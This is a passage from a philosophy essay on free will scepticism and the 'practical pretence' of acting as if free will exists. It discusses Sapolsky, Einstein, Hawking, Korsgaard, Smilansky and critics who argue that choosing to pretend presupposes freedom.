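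Forgiveness is harder to keep. On Sommers's account, Sally forgives someone if what he did was out of character and he is unlikely to do it again. But this sounds more like a decision to trust him. Tom might forgive Nora even though he is sure she will let him down again, and he might refuse to forgive a dying man who can never hurt him again.

Sommers would keep the part of guilt that makes us recognize we have done something regrettable and should act differently in future. He would drop the part that keeps us awake going over it. He concedes that the two are hard to separate, and that someone who loses less sleep over what they did may also be less careful next time.

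### Right and wrong without blame

In *Is Morality Open to the Free Will Skeptic?*, Morris (2023) doubts that a sceptic is even entitled to tell Nora that she did wrong. Some philosophers, such as Manuel Vargas, want to revise the meanings of "free will" and "moral responsibility" so that determinism no longer threatens them. Pereboom objects that this would mislead people, who take these words to imply that wrongdoers deserve blame. Morris replies that people take "morally wrong" to imply this too. He concludes that Pereboom must either withdraw his objection to Vargas or stop using moral language.

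Pereboom changes what moral words ordinarily suggest. He says that without free will, a person's moral worth is more like the value of a car or a work of art. He is also unsure about "ought". If Nora could not have come, it seems false that she ought to have come, and he has some sympathy with the view that all such judgements are false. But he thinks it can be reasonable to say "you ought to come on Friday" to someone who doesn't yet know what she will do. Morris answers that if this is enough to give Nora obligations, compatibilists will say it is enough to make her responsible.

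Pereboom has a better example than the car, a man whose psychological condition makes him unable to stop abusing an animal. Pereboom thinks the abuse is still wrong, even though it may be false that the man ought to stop. People commonly say "It was wrong, but he couldn't help it" about small children and about patients with dementia who hit their nurses. It would be much odder to say that someone is morally responsible for a cruel act but doesn't deserve any blame for it. So Pereboom has a reason to keep using the word "wrong" while refusing to revise the meaning of "responsible".

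Morris also cites experiments in which people who judged an act immoral tended to want to blame whoever did it and to say that he acted freely. But this shows only that the judgements usually go together. Similarly, people who think a film is good usually want to recommend it, but "good" doesn't mean "something I want to recommend".

His argument about "ought" is more of a problem for sceptics who deny leeway. If Tom denies leeway, he can say that it would have been better if Nora had come, and that she should come next time, but he may have to stop saying that she ought to have come. A sceptic who denies only desert can still say that.

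### "Still crappy at it"

Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, argues in *Determined* (2023) that nobody has free will and so nobody deserves anything. Towards the end of the book he admits, in a line the magazine Tikkun quoted in an interview with him, "99% of the time I can't remotely achieve that mindset". He told Crockett (2023), in *Everything Is Embedded in What Came Before*, that he copes with his view by "hypocritically" ignoring it 99 per cent of the time, and that after half a century of not believing in free will he was "still crappy at it".

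Sapolsky has not changed his mind since. In *In defense of our lives as biological machines* (2025), he agrees with his critics that people can act on their desires, for example by ordering chocolate ice cream, but he denies that they freely became people who want it.

The 99 per cent is not a measurement, and it covers more than resentment. Sapolsky told Crockett that his instincts are nearly always those of a ship's captain, which concerns decisions rather than blame. Still, he plainly finds it very hard to feel as he thinks he should. His difficulty gives some support to Strawson's first claim, since few people can have had a stronger motive or more time to practise. But he is only one person, and others, such as the psychologist Susan Blackmore, report more success.

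Sapolsky's admission is weaker evidence of what he believes. He told Tikkun that he still feels "indefensibly happy" when someone praises his book. He can't help the feeling, but he rejects the judgement that might go with it, that he deserves a more comfortable life than other people. Similarly, a nervous passenger may grip the armrest throughout a flight that she knows is safe. Sapolsky has also acted on his judgement despite his feelings, when he gave expert testimony to help a neo-Nazi avoid the death penalty. He says that it felt "unbelievably dissonant".

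But this defence doesn't cover someone who ignores his view nearly all the time, because he is probably making judgements that conflict with it, as well as having feelings. If he is rude back to a colleague because he thinks the colleague deserves it, he has endorsed his resentment, at least for the moment. Sapolsky suggests making the effort to apply the view where it matters most, for example on a jury, or as a parent whose child isn't learning to read. That seems sensible, although the effort may also matter to people who are blamed in everyday disputes, such as the colleague.

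Sommers expects only gradual progress. He describes Joshua, an Orthodox Jew from Brooklyn who argues with an atheist friend, reads widely for several years and finds that he no longer believes in God. Joshua still feels guilty if he doesn't fast on Yom Kippur, but his life has changed. Sommers thinks belief in desert can fade in the same way. He says losing religious faith is a better comparison than giving up induction, because there are serious arguments that nobody deserves blame, and we have no comparable reason to try to give up induction.

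He is right about that, but Joshua could meet plenty of contented atheists, whereas it is hard to point to a community whose members don't resent each other. Sommers mentions Buddhist masters who say they have largely overcome the sense of self, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

In his earlier dissertation, Sommers imagines a sceptic called Jack whose wife has an affair. At first Jack hates her, as anyone else might. After a few days he thinks about what led up to the affair, including his own behaviour, and the hatred weakens, though he may still leave her. This seems believable, but plenty of people who believe in free will also calm down after a few days. Sommers also has lapses. As a Boston Red Sox fan, he can't enjoy baseball unless he feels that the New York Yankees deserve to lose, and he allows himself this because it doesn't hurt anyone.

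### Detention as quarantine

Public policy depends less on whether people can control their feelings. We don't let victims choose the sentence, partly because we expect them to be angry. So even if nobody could stop resenting criminals, a country could still stop using the idea that they deserve to suffer as a reason to punish them.

Pereboom proposes to model detention on quarantine. We may confine someone with a dangerous infection even though he has done nothing to deserve it, and on the same grounds we may confine a dangerous criminal. Sapolsky, who favours a similar model, compares the criminal to a car with faulty brakes, which we keep off the road without thinking it deserves this. He told Crockett that we should restrict such a person only as much as safety requires and find out what made him dangerous. He would apply the same reasoning to success, so a good neurosurgeon would not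 think she had earned a higher salary. He admits that he has no good answer to the worry that fewer people would then train as neurosurgeons.

The philosopher Fischer, in a review of *Determined*, objects that quarantine ends when the patient recovers, so we would have had to release Hitler if we were sure he had sincerely repented. Fischer also discusses Anders Breivik, who shot dead 69 people at a Norwegian summer camp. Breivik was sentenced to 21 years, the longest term available, and lives in three rooms with a treadmill and a PlayStation. Sapolsky finds the Norwegian approach appealing, and quotes a survivor who thinks Breivik should go free after 21 years if he is no longer dangerous. Fischer asks why a sceptic would hold him even that long if he became harmless sooner.

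A sceptic could answer that long sentences deter other people. Sommers's Sally wants the burglar in jail partly for this reason. But the comparison with quarantine doesn't justify this, since we don't keep patients in hospital after they recover to make other people more careful about infection. If the burglar doesn't deserve his sentence, she needs some other justification for using him as a warning. The quarantine model may also permit too much. We quarantine people who haven't yet infected anybody, so it seems we could also detain people who are likely to be violent but haven't yet hurt anyone.

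Strawson would also object that when we punish an offender, we continue to treat him as a member of the moral community. The offender may accept the punishment as his due, which Sapolsky's car can't do. A repentant offender could still accept detention to keep other people safe, much as a considerate person with an infection stays at home. But he could not see it as a way to atone for what he did, and some offenders, like many victims, want there to be one.

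## What is it to act as if free will exists while believing it does not?

Sapolsky denies free will but ignores this view 99 per cent of the time, which he counts as a failing. Other people who deny free will act as if it existed as a matter of policy, and some think everyone else should too. This policy is the practical pretence. Some supporters mean it to cover how they treat wrongdoers, while others mean how they make decisions or how it feels to act. Their reasons also differ, and a good reason to blame people as if they were free may not be a reason to make one's own decisions as if one were free.

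### Einstein and the murderer

The best-known statement of this position comes from Albert Einstein, in a 1929 interview with the poet George Sylvester Viereck for an American magazine. The Saturday Evening Post's *Albert Einstein* (2010) reprints part of the conversation. Einstein says he is a determinist and does not believe in free will, but in practice he is "compelled to act as if freedom of the will existed". If he wants to live in a civilised community, he says, "I must act as if man is a responsible being." WIST (2008), a collection of quotations, includes the next lines, in which Einstein says he knows that "philosophically" a murderer is not responsible for his crime, and may consider him guiltless, but would rather not take tea with him.

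Viereck published an edited version in his book *Glimpses of the Great* (1930), in which Einstein says that to live in a civilised society "I must act responsibly". In the 1929 wording, Einstein treats other people as responsible, but here he only commits to behaving well himself. A sceptic about free will can keep her promises without pretending anything, so the edit removed most of what made the remark interesting.

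Einstein's reason for acting as if free will exists is social. People who live together hold each other to account, and someone who refused to do so would find it hard to run a household or a laboratory. But his example of avoiding a murderer he thinks guiltless doesn't illustrate this, because a man who does that is acting on his real belief that murderers are dangerous or unpleasant. He would avoid a savage dog for the same reason. Einstein would have been pretending if he had told the murderer that he deserved to suffer, but he doesn't say whether he would have done so.

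### Hawking's effective theory

Hawking argued in a lecture that everything is determined but might as well not be. He thought we should act as if we were free because we don't know what has been determined. Physicists can't solve the exact equations for a large number of particles, so they use what he called an effective theory, an approximation that replaces the particles with a few quantities such as density and temperature. A human brain contains about a hundred million billion billion particles, too many for us to calculate what someone will do. Even if we could, making the prediction might change what the person did. Hawking therefore suggested adopting the effective theory that people have free will and are responsible for their actions.

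Hawking may not be pretending. He also proposes unpredictability as a test of whether an organism has free will, and by that test people do have it. But this is a poor test, because we can't predict next month's weather either, and we don't consider the weather responsible for anything.

The comparison with physics has a similar weakness. Engineers use fluid mechanics because it gives nearly the right answers, but Hawking admits that the theory of free will is "not very good at predicting human behaviour", so we need some other reason to use it. Ignorance does give us a reason to deliberate, because a diner who doesn't know what he will order still has something to decide. But he isn't pretending not to know, and he can decide without assuming that he has leeway or could deserve anything.

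Hawking's other reason is closer to Einstein's. He thinks a society whose members feel responsible for their actions is more likely to work together, survive and spread its values. He also rejects the idea that we should punish people less for what they do under stress, since "almost free will" makes no sense to him, and he says lighter punishment would make such crimes more likely.

Whether the remark about deterrence is true depends on how well people under stress respond to threats, but his view of free will doesn't support the conclusion. Approximations work better in some cases than in others. Engineers, for example, stop treating air as a continuous substance at very high altitudes, where the molecules are too far apart. If free will is also an approximation, we should expect it to fit some people less well, such as those under extreme stress.

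### A useful feeling

The psychologist Susan Blackmore asked scientists and philosophers how they lived with their views on free will. In *Living without free will* (2013), she says she was amazed by how many of them chose to live "as if" they had free will.

One was Daniel Wegner, a psychologist who argued that the sense of consciously causing our own actions is always, strictly speaking, mistaken. He told her that he lived "as if" he had free will, and that he thought nearly everyone who was happy and healthy did the same. In his view, the feeling of being an agent helps us keep track of what we have done, as opposed to what other people or the world have done. If a glass falls off the table, for example, it is useful to know whether you knocked it.

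The philosopher Patricia Churchland gave a similar answer. She thinks the brain is a causal machine, but that people have a useful illusion of consciously listing their options, comparing them and choosing. In her view, one simply holds both thoughts in mind. When Blackmore asked whether she was happy to call this an illusion and then behave as though it were real, Churchland compared it to morality, and said it was useful for people to have the illusion that moral claims are really true.

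Wegner's reason is personal wellbeing. He says only that people who live this way tend to be better off, not that society would fall apart if he gave up the "as if". His policy is also much less active than Einstein's. Wegner didn't have to pretend to feel like an agent, just as nobody has to pretend that a straight stick looks bent in water. He had the feeling anyway and saw no point in fighting it. We can learn little from this about whether he should have blamed his colleagues.

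Not everyone Blackmore spoke to disbelieved in free will while acting as if it existed. Searle and the consciousness researcher Stuart Hameroff said they had no choice but to believe in free will, and people who can't help believing something aren't pretending to believe it. Kevin O'Regan, who had thought of himself as a robot since childhood, said that everyone believes in free will, even robots. But Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was content to see his own life as determined, and Blackmore herself tries to live without the illusion of free will.

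### The wager

A different argument for assuming that we are free resembles Pascal's wager about God:

1. Either people have libertarian free will or they don't.
2. If they do, anyone who assumes so is right, and can use her freedom well.
3. If they don't, nobody has any free control over what she assumes, so she loses nothing by assuming that she is free.
4. So everyone should assume that she is free.

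In an essay on free will, Brian Tomasik (2014) describes how he defended a wager of this kind in 2007, although he thought libertarian free will unlikely. He reasoned that a free attempt to believe in free will could succeed only if we had free will. The next year he read another writer's account of free will, tried to fit it into his own framework and eventually realized that he wasn't making sense. He now calls the 2007 essay confused and holds the compatibilist view that people have free will even if their brains work deterministically.

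The mistake is in the third premise. Even if nobody has leeway, what people assume still affects what happens to them and to others. Suppose a mother isn't sure whether her son, who is addicted to heroin, has free will. She bets that he does, decides that he deserves to be punished for stealing from her, and doesn't speak to him for five years. If he has no free will, they have lost those years to a punishment he didn't deserve. She may have been unable to act differently, but it doesn't follow that she lost nothing. The lazy argument rests on much the same mistake, that a choice makes no difference if it was already fixed.

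The wager is partly right. If nobody deserves blame, the mother doesn't deserve any for betting wrongly. But she presumably cares less about blame than about her son.

A more modest bet is often sensible. A smoker who assumes he can quit will lose only some effort if he is wrong, and may live longer if he is right. However, he is betting that trying will work, which a determinist can also believe.

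### What the pretender believes

The wager recommends belief, whereas the practical pretence is for people who don't believe. Suppose Ruth, a head teacher, thinks that nobody ever deserves praise or blame. She says so to her husband and to anyone else who asks her seriously. At school she tells a boy who has been bullying a classmate that he deserves his detention, and tells the winner of the maths prize that she has earned it. Ruth has a settled belief, a way of behaving that doesn't match it, and a reason for the mismatch, which is that she thinks the school runs better this way. (Critics say that in adopting the policy she uses the very freedom she denies, which is a separate problem.)

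The philosopher Richard Joyce has worked out a policy like Ruth's for morality as a whole. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he argues that no moral judgement is true, but that people may do well to keep thinking and talking in moral terms as a kind of make-believe. Someone who follows this policy, called moral fictionalism, may say at home that stealing is wrong, and even feel it strongly, but will deny it in a philosophy seminar, where she examines what she says elsewhere. Joyce thinks her considered answer shows what she really believes.

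He thinks the make-believe is worth having because it helps with self-control. A lazy man who has decided to get fit might tell himself that he *must* do at least fifty sit-ups a day. He knows that nothing terrible will happen if he does forty-nine. But if he reconsiders the number every morning, he will soon be doing none, so he gets more exercise by treating the rule as absolute. Similarly, someone tempted to cheat may resist better if she thinks "that would be wrong" than if she works out her long-term interests each time.

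Ruth's state of mind is easy to confuse with several others, including ordinary belief. A father who plays shop with his daughter and pays for a plastic cake with pebbles is pretending. If he starts to worry that she has given him the wrong change, he has forgotten that it's a game. Likewise, if Ruth gets angry with the bully and spends ten minutes thinking that he really deserves to suffer, she isn't pretending while she thinks it. Sapolsky's lapses may be of this kind.

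Another way to do this is to accept a premise for a purpose. A juror who privately suspects that the defendant is guilty must still presume that he is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise. She reasons from that presumption in the jury room, but she needn't believe it or pretend to. Jones (2003), in *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?*, draws the same distinction between believing a scientific theory and having a practical commitment to behave in accordance with it. Some philosophers hold that scientists need only the commitment, but Jones presents evidence that scientists do believe their theories. If he is right, a sceptic who reasons all day from the premise that people are free may find it hard not to start believing it.

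The third is having a feeling without believing it, like Wegner's. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls some states of this kind "aliefs", automatic responses that combine a way of seeing something, a feeling and an impulse to act, and that can persist even when the person knows better. In one of her examples, people hesitate to eat what they know is fudge because it is shaped like dog faeces. Scherbart (2013), in *Determinism, Alief, and Observer-Dependent Freedom*, suggests that people who no longer believe in free will could strengthen an alief in it by reflecting on books, films and memories that inspire a sense of freedom, and by watching how they talk to themselves. He hopes this would prevent the bad effects that some psychologists attribute to disbelief. The proposal resembles the pretence, but its result is different, because Ruth chooses what to say to the bully, while someone with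 an alief feels free whether or not she has chosen to.

### Useful fictions

The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger defended acting on assumptions one knows to be false as early as 1911, in *The Philosophy of "As If"*. He distinguished hypotheses, which scientists put forward hoping they will turn out to be true, from fictions, which people know to be false but use because they work. Fine's *Fictionalism* (1998) describes this philosophy as perhaps the fullest expression of fictionalism, the view that a theory or concept can be reliable in use without being true. Vaihinger built on Kant's view that ideas such as God and the soul can guide our thinking even though we can't know whether anything corresponds to them. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Hans Vaihinger*, Vaihinger attached particular importance to the idea of freedom.

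Johan Dahlbeck has applied Vaihinger's approach to teaching. A teacher feels that she ought to control what happens in her classroom, but often finds that she doesn't. In *The educational fiction of agential control*, Dahlbeck (2022) suggests that she can treat her control as a valuable fiction. Another version of the paper, *Confessions of a causal determinist*, explains that a fiction differs from an illusion because one can affirm it without believing it.

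A fictionalist also needs to explain what she means when she speaks. Wallace (2007), in *Mental Fictionalism*, describes one common answer. A philosopher who doubts that numbers exist can go on saying that 2 + 2 = 4 if she means "in the mathematical fiction, 2 + 2 = 4". In the same way, Ruth's "you deserve this detention" could be short for "in the fiction that people have free will, you deserve this detention". Wallace distinguishes the claim that people already speak this way from the recommendation that they start. Only the recommendation is plausible for talk of desert, because most people who say that a bully deserved what he got mean it literally.

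In some cases we can explain why a false assumption is reliable. A newspaper reports that the sun will set at 7.52, as if the sun moved around a stationary earth. The time is right because it depends only on how the two move relative to each other, so someone who plans an evening walk by it is not misled about when it will get dark. Vaihinger thought that fictions should drop out in this way before we reach a result.

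The psychologist Steven Pinker once offered a different explanation, which *Free Will is a Necessary Fiction (They Claim)*, a critical survey of such views, quotes from his *How the Mind Works*. He compares free will to the perfect circles and infinite straight lines of geometry, which don't exist but are close enough to real things for the theorems to be useful. Similarly, he says, ethics needs to idealise people as agents whose behaviour is uncaused, and they are close enough to this as long as nobody is coercing them and their reasoning hasn't broken down.

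Pinker's comparison doesn't work, because an ordinary choice isn't nearly uncaused in the way that a wheel can be nearly circular. A theft committed after calm thought has just as many causes as one committed in a panic. The comparison suits rationality and self-control much better, since people have those in degrees. The survey reports that in a later book, *The Blank Slate*, Pinker no longer treats free will as a necessary fiction.

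### Acting under the idea of freedom

Kant believed that we have free will, though people who recommend pretending that we do sometimes sound like him, because he held that a rational being must act "under the idea of freedom". *Kant on Free Will* (Pereboom 2026) explains that he thought human beings are the undetermined sources of their actions, even though causes determine every event in the natural world. He also thought that we can't establish this from evidence. Theoretical argument can show at most that believing it involves no inconsistency, and our justification for believing it has to be practical.

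In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagines a prince who threatens to execute a man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could, because he knows that he ought to. Kant concludes that our awareness of duty reveals our freedom. The Kantian philosopher Korsgaard thinks this is closer to the truth than his earlier attempt to derive morality from freedom. Sceptics can reply that if the man isn't free to refuse, it may be false that he ought to, however certain he feels.

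Korsgaard's own account of acting under the idea of freedom, in her 1992 Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, is nearer to the practical pretence. An animal, she says, acts on its desires, but a person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. It may look to an observer as if the strongest desire wins, but to the person deciding, it is as if there were something over and above all her desires, namely herself, that chooses between them. Korsgaard says this describes what it is like to be reflectively conscious and doesn't prove that such a self exists.

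Korsgaard had earlier illustrated the point with a thought experiment. In it, you know that a device in your brain is programming everything you do today by working through your thoughts. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device must have made you decide this. To rebel, you go shopping instead, then realise that it must have made you do that too. Trying to outguess the device is futile. Kahn (2017), in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, quotes her conclusion that you can get on with your day only if you put the programming out of your mind and choose as a free person would.

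A person can ignore something without pretending it is false. A pianist who ignores the audience while she plays doesn't have to imagine an empty hall. Likewise, someone deciding between working and shopping can leave determinism out of her thoughts because it has no bearing on which would be better. If that is all Korsgaard means, a sceptic can agree with her without pretending anything.

Acting as if one were free, in Korsgaard's sense, also can't be advice, since according to her everyone who makes a choice already does it. A person could at least decide against the policies of Einstein and Ruth. Kahn raises a related objection to Korsgaard's ethics. She argues that choosing freely means acting on a principle that one could will as a universal law. But if everyone necessarily chooses as if they were free, then it seems that everyone, including a liar, necessarily chooses as if they were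 following this principle, so the principle can't require the liar to act differently.

Dana Nelkin's *Two Standpoints and the Belief in Freedom* (2000) raises a more general objection to dividing up our thinking in this way. Many Kantians say that we regard human behaviour as determined when we explain it and regard ourselves as free when we decide what to do, and that these two standpoints don't conflict because we take them at different times or for different purposes. Nelkin replies that the same person takes both. If someone believes in determinism and also believes that she is free in a sense that determinism rules out, her beliefs contradict each other, whichever standpoint she takes at the moment. In the same way, a doctor who believed at work that smoking is dangerous and at home that it is harmless would have contradictory beliefs.

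If Kantians answer that the practical attitude isn't really a belief, they have to explain what it is and why having it commits someone to the claim that they are free. Nelkin instead argues that we are free, which would avoid the conflict. Her dissertation, *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995), takes up the Kantian thought that reason can't be the source of an illusory idea. She argues that rational deliberators have a sense of freedom because they are rational deliberators, and that if so, they are free. Sceptics will ask why reason couldn't mislead us about this, particularly if our ability to reason evolved.

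Nelkin's objection doesn't apply to the practical pretence, because Ruth's belief about whether the bully deserves his detention is the same at school as at home. The pretence would help less with deliberation if van Inwagen were right that a person must actually believe her options are open in order to deliberate. Pretending that two doors are both unlocked, for example, doesn't enable anyone to decide which one to leave by.

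### Smilansky's illusionism

The philosopher Saul Smilansky holds a view he calls illusionism, which readers often confuse with the practical pretence. He thinks that libertarian free will doesn't exist, that most people believe in it, and that it is largely good that they do. He thinks the belief supports, among other things, moral commitment, respect for other people and a sense that one's achievements are worth something. Whether it has these benefits is partly a question for psychology.

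Ruth knows the bully doesn't deserve his detention, whereas the people Smilansky describes think he does and may never have doubted it. They aren't following a policy, and telling them to pretend would spoil the illusion, because people can only pretend to believe in free will once they have stopped believing in it. A pretence can also be completely public. Ruth could explain hers at a staff meeting and persuade the other teachers to join in, but explaining an illusion puts it at risk.

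*Free Will is a Necessary Fiction (They Claim)* objects that Smilansky's view leads to two classes of people, a few philosophers and scientists who know the truth and a majority whom they have to mislead. This is a little unfair, because Smilansky says that people already have these illusions and that he isn't recommending that anyone create them. But he does think that removing them would often be harmful, so he has a reason to keep quiet that Ruth doesn't have, although he has published a book on the subject.

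Churchland's answers to Blackmore contain something of both views. She says that she holds two thoughts in her mind at once, and she knows that one of them is an illusion. But when she says that it is useful for people to have the illusion that morality is really true, she seems to be talking about people who don't know it is an illusion.

### The menu and the thief

Suppose a sceptic about both leeway and desert compares the fish with the lasagne at a restaurant, prefers the fish and orders it. If she also pretends that she could have ordered the lasagne with everything up to that moment the same, this doesn't change the price or quality of either dish. She doesn't need the pretence in order to decide, because it is enough that she doesn't yet know what she will order and expects to get whatever she judges best. The pretence drops out here, as Vaihinger wanted, but only because it played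 no part in her decision.

Pretending to have free will may help more with decisions that take a long time to carry out. Suppose Skye means to visit her mother in two weeks but suspects that she won't. She might find it easier to go if she told herself "I can do this, whatever has happened up to now". Like the man's rule about sit-ups, this would be a false thought that helps her do what she already thinks best.

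In the afternoon the same woman has to sentence a man who has stolen laptops from student flats. She thinks a year in prison would be enough to protect other students and discourage other thieves. The usual sentence, based on what people think such a thief deserves, is eighteen months. If she gives him a year, her pretence has made no difference to the sentence. If she gives him eighteen months, he spends an extra six months in prison for a reason she believes to be false.

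She might say that public confidence in the courts depends on giving thieves what people think they deserve. That could be true, but she would then be justifying the sentence by its effects, and should ask whether they are worth six months of a man's life. Blackmore thinks courts should ask of every punishment whether it would do any good to the offender, the victims or society. Tomasik makes a similar point with an imaginary robot called Willy, who likes the sound of breaking cookie jars. Scolding has no effect on Willy until his programmer makes him dislike it, after which he mostly leaves the jars alone. The scolding works because Willy wants to avoid it, whether or not he deserves it.

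If a judge who doesn't believe in free will tells a thief that he deserves his sentence, she is lying to him, because he will take her to mean it. He doesn't know that she is pretending, as an audience knows that an actor is. She could instead say truthfully that the law holds him responsible, even if she privately disagrees with the law, just as a juror can presume that someone is innocent while suspecting that he isn't. The science writer Matt Ridley has called full responsibility "a necessary fiction without which the law would flounder", but the judge can apply the legal rule without pretending that the thief is fully responsible.

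Scherbart thinks the law may need changing. Some legal scholars argue that American criminal law assumes that a convicted person could have done otherwise. If nobody ever could, it may be impossible to convict anyone legally. Scherbart proposes adding a concept to the law, "free will2", which would depend on how a hypothetical observer would judge the offender. Courts could then truthfully find that a thief had free will2. This might make convictions lawful, but it would not show that the thief deserves to suffer, because a new legal definition doesn't change the facts about the thief.

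The best argument for pretending in court is that it could protect the thief. Suppose the judge learns that a widely reported ten-year sentence would end laptop thefts in the city. If she acted as if people could deserve punishment, she would refuse to impose it, since nobody thinks a laptop thief deserves ten years. She would also refuse to imprison an innocent man as an example to others. The sceptic could therefore use the fiction of desert as an upper limit, never punishing anyone more than he would deserve if he had free will, and punishing him less whenever less would do. That policy avoids the extra six months. But the sceptic may not need the fiction even for this, if she thinks people have a right not to be used merely as a warning to others, whether or not they are free.

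## Does acting as if you were free require the freedom you deny?

Ruth, the head teacher who tells pupils what they deserve while believing that nobody deserves anything, chose this policy because she thought the school would run better. Critics of the practical pretence say that her choice gives her away. She thought about pretending, thought about not pretending, and picked one, much as someone with free will would. This charge is the presupposition critique:

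1. Pretending to have free will is something a person decides to do.
2. A person can decide between pretending and not pretending only if both are open to her.
3. If both are open to her, she has free will.
4. So anyone who decides to pretend that she has free will really has it.

If deciding to pretend shows that Ruth is free, so does any other decision, such as having toast for breakfast, and the critic could have refuted her without mentioning the pretence. The pretence only makes her look more foolish, because she seems to use free will to pretend that she has it.

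Some critics claim that anyone who pretends to be free really is free, and others only that she must believe she is. Still others object to the advice to pretend, because it seems to imply that people could either follow it or not. A sceptic may be able to answer some of these objections better than others.

### Does anyone decide to pretend?

The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that our feeling of agency is so strong that "we have no choice but to pretend that we do choose". David Heddle, a physicist, objected that acting is voluntary, so Coyne must believe that he can freely choose to pretend that he can freely choose. In *Amateur theologians* (2013), Coyne answers that he never chose the feeling, freely or otherwise. He thinks it almost certainly comes from his genes, because nearly everybody has it whatever their experience.

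This is a good answer as far as the feeling goes. One of Coyne's readers compares the feeling to watching a 3D film, in which the audience involuntarily sees things stick out of the screen, even though they know that nothing does.

But Coyne had also told a critic that he would go on making "should" statements and would act as though he had free choices. That sounds more like a policy, and people can usually choose how they talk. Part of the trouble is that "acting" can mean doing something or playing a part. Another reader remarks that someone who acts in the second sense "might be doing Shakespeare". Coyne mostly seems to mean the first sense, but Heddle's argument depends on the second.

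So the first premise is false of people who merely feel free and true of Ruth, but it isn't true of every pretender. A teacher might pick up the phrase "you deserve it" from her own teachers, stop believing it at forty, and keep saying it out of habit. She would be keeping up a pretence she never decided to start. Her case does little to help sceptics who recommend the pretence, because they are asking people to decide to pretend.

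### Two senses of "open"

The second and third premises use the word "open", and the argument works only if it means the same in both.

It could mean that Ruth doesn't yet know what she will do, and that she will do whichever she judges best. Both options were probably open to her in that sense, but a sceptic can accept this, because it is much weaker than leeway.

Or it could mean that Ruth had leeway. The third premise is then true for anyone who means leeway by "free will". But the second premise becomes the claim that nobody can decide anything without leeway, which a sceptic about leeway denies, so the critic needs an argument for it. The openness principle doesn't provide one, even if it is true, because it concerns what a person must presume when she deliberates, not what she is able to do.

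If "free will" means the control that would make someone deserve praise or blame, the third premise fails in either sense. Ruth could agree that she had full leeway when she chose her policy and still deny that she deserves any credit for it.

Blackmore deals with the critique in a parenthesis. She says some people accept that free will is an illusion and choose to stay deluded, then adds that earlier events and circumstances cause this choice, so it isn't free. In her view, people obviously make choices, and critics confuse this ability with free will. We could tell Ruth's story the same way. She spent a bad year at a school with no discipline, she is cautious by temperament, and a colleague told her that children need to hear the word "deserve". These things led her to think the matter over and decide as she did, and nothing in the story conflicts with her beliefs.

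The colleague's advice was one of the causes. Heddle thinks Coyne cannot affect what other people do if everything they do is predetermined. Coyne replies that he is part of other people's environment, so what he says can influence them, and that these effects are predetermined too. One of his readers is still puzzled about what it could mean to claim that people would have behaved differently if Coyne hadn't said what he said, given that he had to say it. Another reader answers that the same puzzle would arise about the moon and the tides, but it doesn't bother anyone there. We know roughly what the sea would do without the moon, even though the moon's presence is also determined.

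This reply defends Ruth only against the charge of contradiction. A libertarian can tell the same story about the bad year and the colleague, and add that these influences inclined her towards the policy without determining her choice. We can't tell from her decision whether she or the libertarian is right.

### Phil picks a theory

Allen's *Choose Your Illusion* tries to do better by describing a pretender who is the only possible cause of his own choice. Allen argues against illusionism, which he takes to include the advice that people who no longer believe in free will should deceive themselves into believing in it again.

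He invents a philosopher called Phil, who finds that he believes three things that can't all be true: that he makes free choices, that determinism is true, and that if determinism is true, his choices are not up to him. Phil first tries giving up the belief that he makes free choices. His religion stops making sense, because he can't see why God would reward or punish anybody, and he loses his pride in himself and his respect for other people. When he notices that he is withholding praise from those close to him, he decides he can't live like this.

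Next he gives up determinism, but then his choices seem to happen by luck. He considers the theory that people themselves, rather than events in their brains, cause their choices, but quickly dismisses it as unscientific. Last he tries compatibilism, which makes him feel like an executive who appoints a committee to advise him and then lets the loudest members make his decisions.

The illusionist then tells Phil to pretend that he makes free choices. Allen thinks Phil knows too much to pretend this in a general way, so he has to pretend either that compatibilism is true or that nothing determines his choices. Both seem false to him, so neither is more attractive than the other, and neither can cause him to choose it. Allen compares him to a sick man with no appetite who must force himself to eat one of the dishes he is offered. If Phil does manage to choose, the only possible explanation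 is that he settled it himself. His choice would then be avoidable and entirely up to him, and illusionists deny that any choice is.

One such choice would be enough to refute them. But Phil may not need a theory at all. An actor can play Henry V without deciding whether kings rule by divine right or by the consent of Parliament. Most people who believe in free will haven't ever compared theories of it, and Phil could pretend to believe what they believe.

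Even if Phil does need a theory, he can think two theories equally false and still have more reason to pretend that one of them is true. A theatre director knows that Hamlet and Othello are both fictional, but she may choose to stage *Othello* because she has a good actor for Iago. Phil respects science, so he would probably find it easier to pretend to be a compatibilist, who doesn't have to make awkward claims about the brain.

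Suppose, though, that Phil has no preference whatever. It still doesn't follow that nothing else caused his choice, because there may be causes that he hasn't noticed. He may have picked compatibilism because he read about it last, or because he once had a kind teacher who believed it. People are often wrong about such things. Coyne mentions experiments with a kind of Ouija board, in which people think they are moving a pointer that they aren't influencing at all. He also says that when neuroscientists make a person's hand move by stimulating the brain, the person may explain that he was waving at a nurse. (Penfield's patients noticed that they weren't moving their own arms, so people don't always get this wrong.)

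Ties are also easy to break without any special power. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup takes the nearer one. A chess program that rates two moves equally can play the first on its list or choose one at random, and nobody concludes that the program determined itself.

Allen could insist that Phil's choice had no other cause, not even an unnoticed one. But he can't learn this from a story about an imaginary man, and if he adds it to the story, he is assuming what he set out to show. The claim would also bring back Phil's worry that undetermined choices happen by luck. Saying that Phil caused the choice himself doesn't explain why he caused that choice rather than another.

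Allen anticipates a reply on Smilansky's behalf, that nobody has to choose the illusion because people already have it. He grants that this may be true of people who have never thought about free will. But Phil has thought about it, so to recover the illusion he would have to obscure something that now seems true to him. Allen suggests that he could do this by dwelling on its horrible implications. But if Phil looks away because he is horrified, his horror is an adequate cause, and he was never indifferent.

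### Must the pretender believe that she is free?

A more cautious critic says that Ruth may have no free will, but that she has to believe she has it whenever she makes a decision, including the decision to pretend. This is the openness principle again. If it is true, and Ruth denies leeway as well as desert, she already contradicts herself when she decides to pretend.

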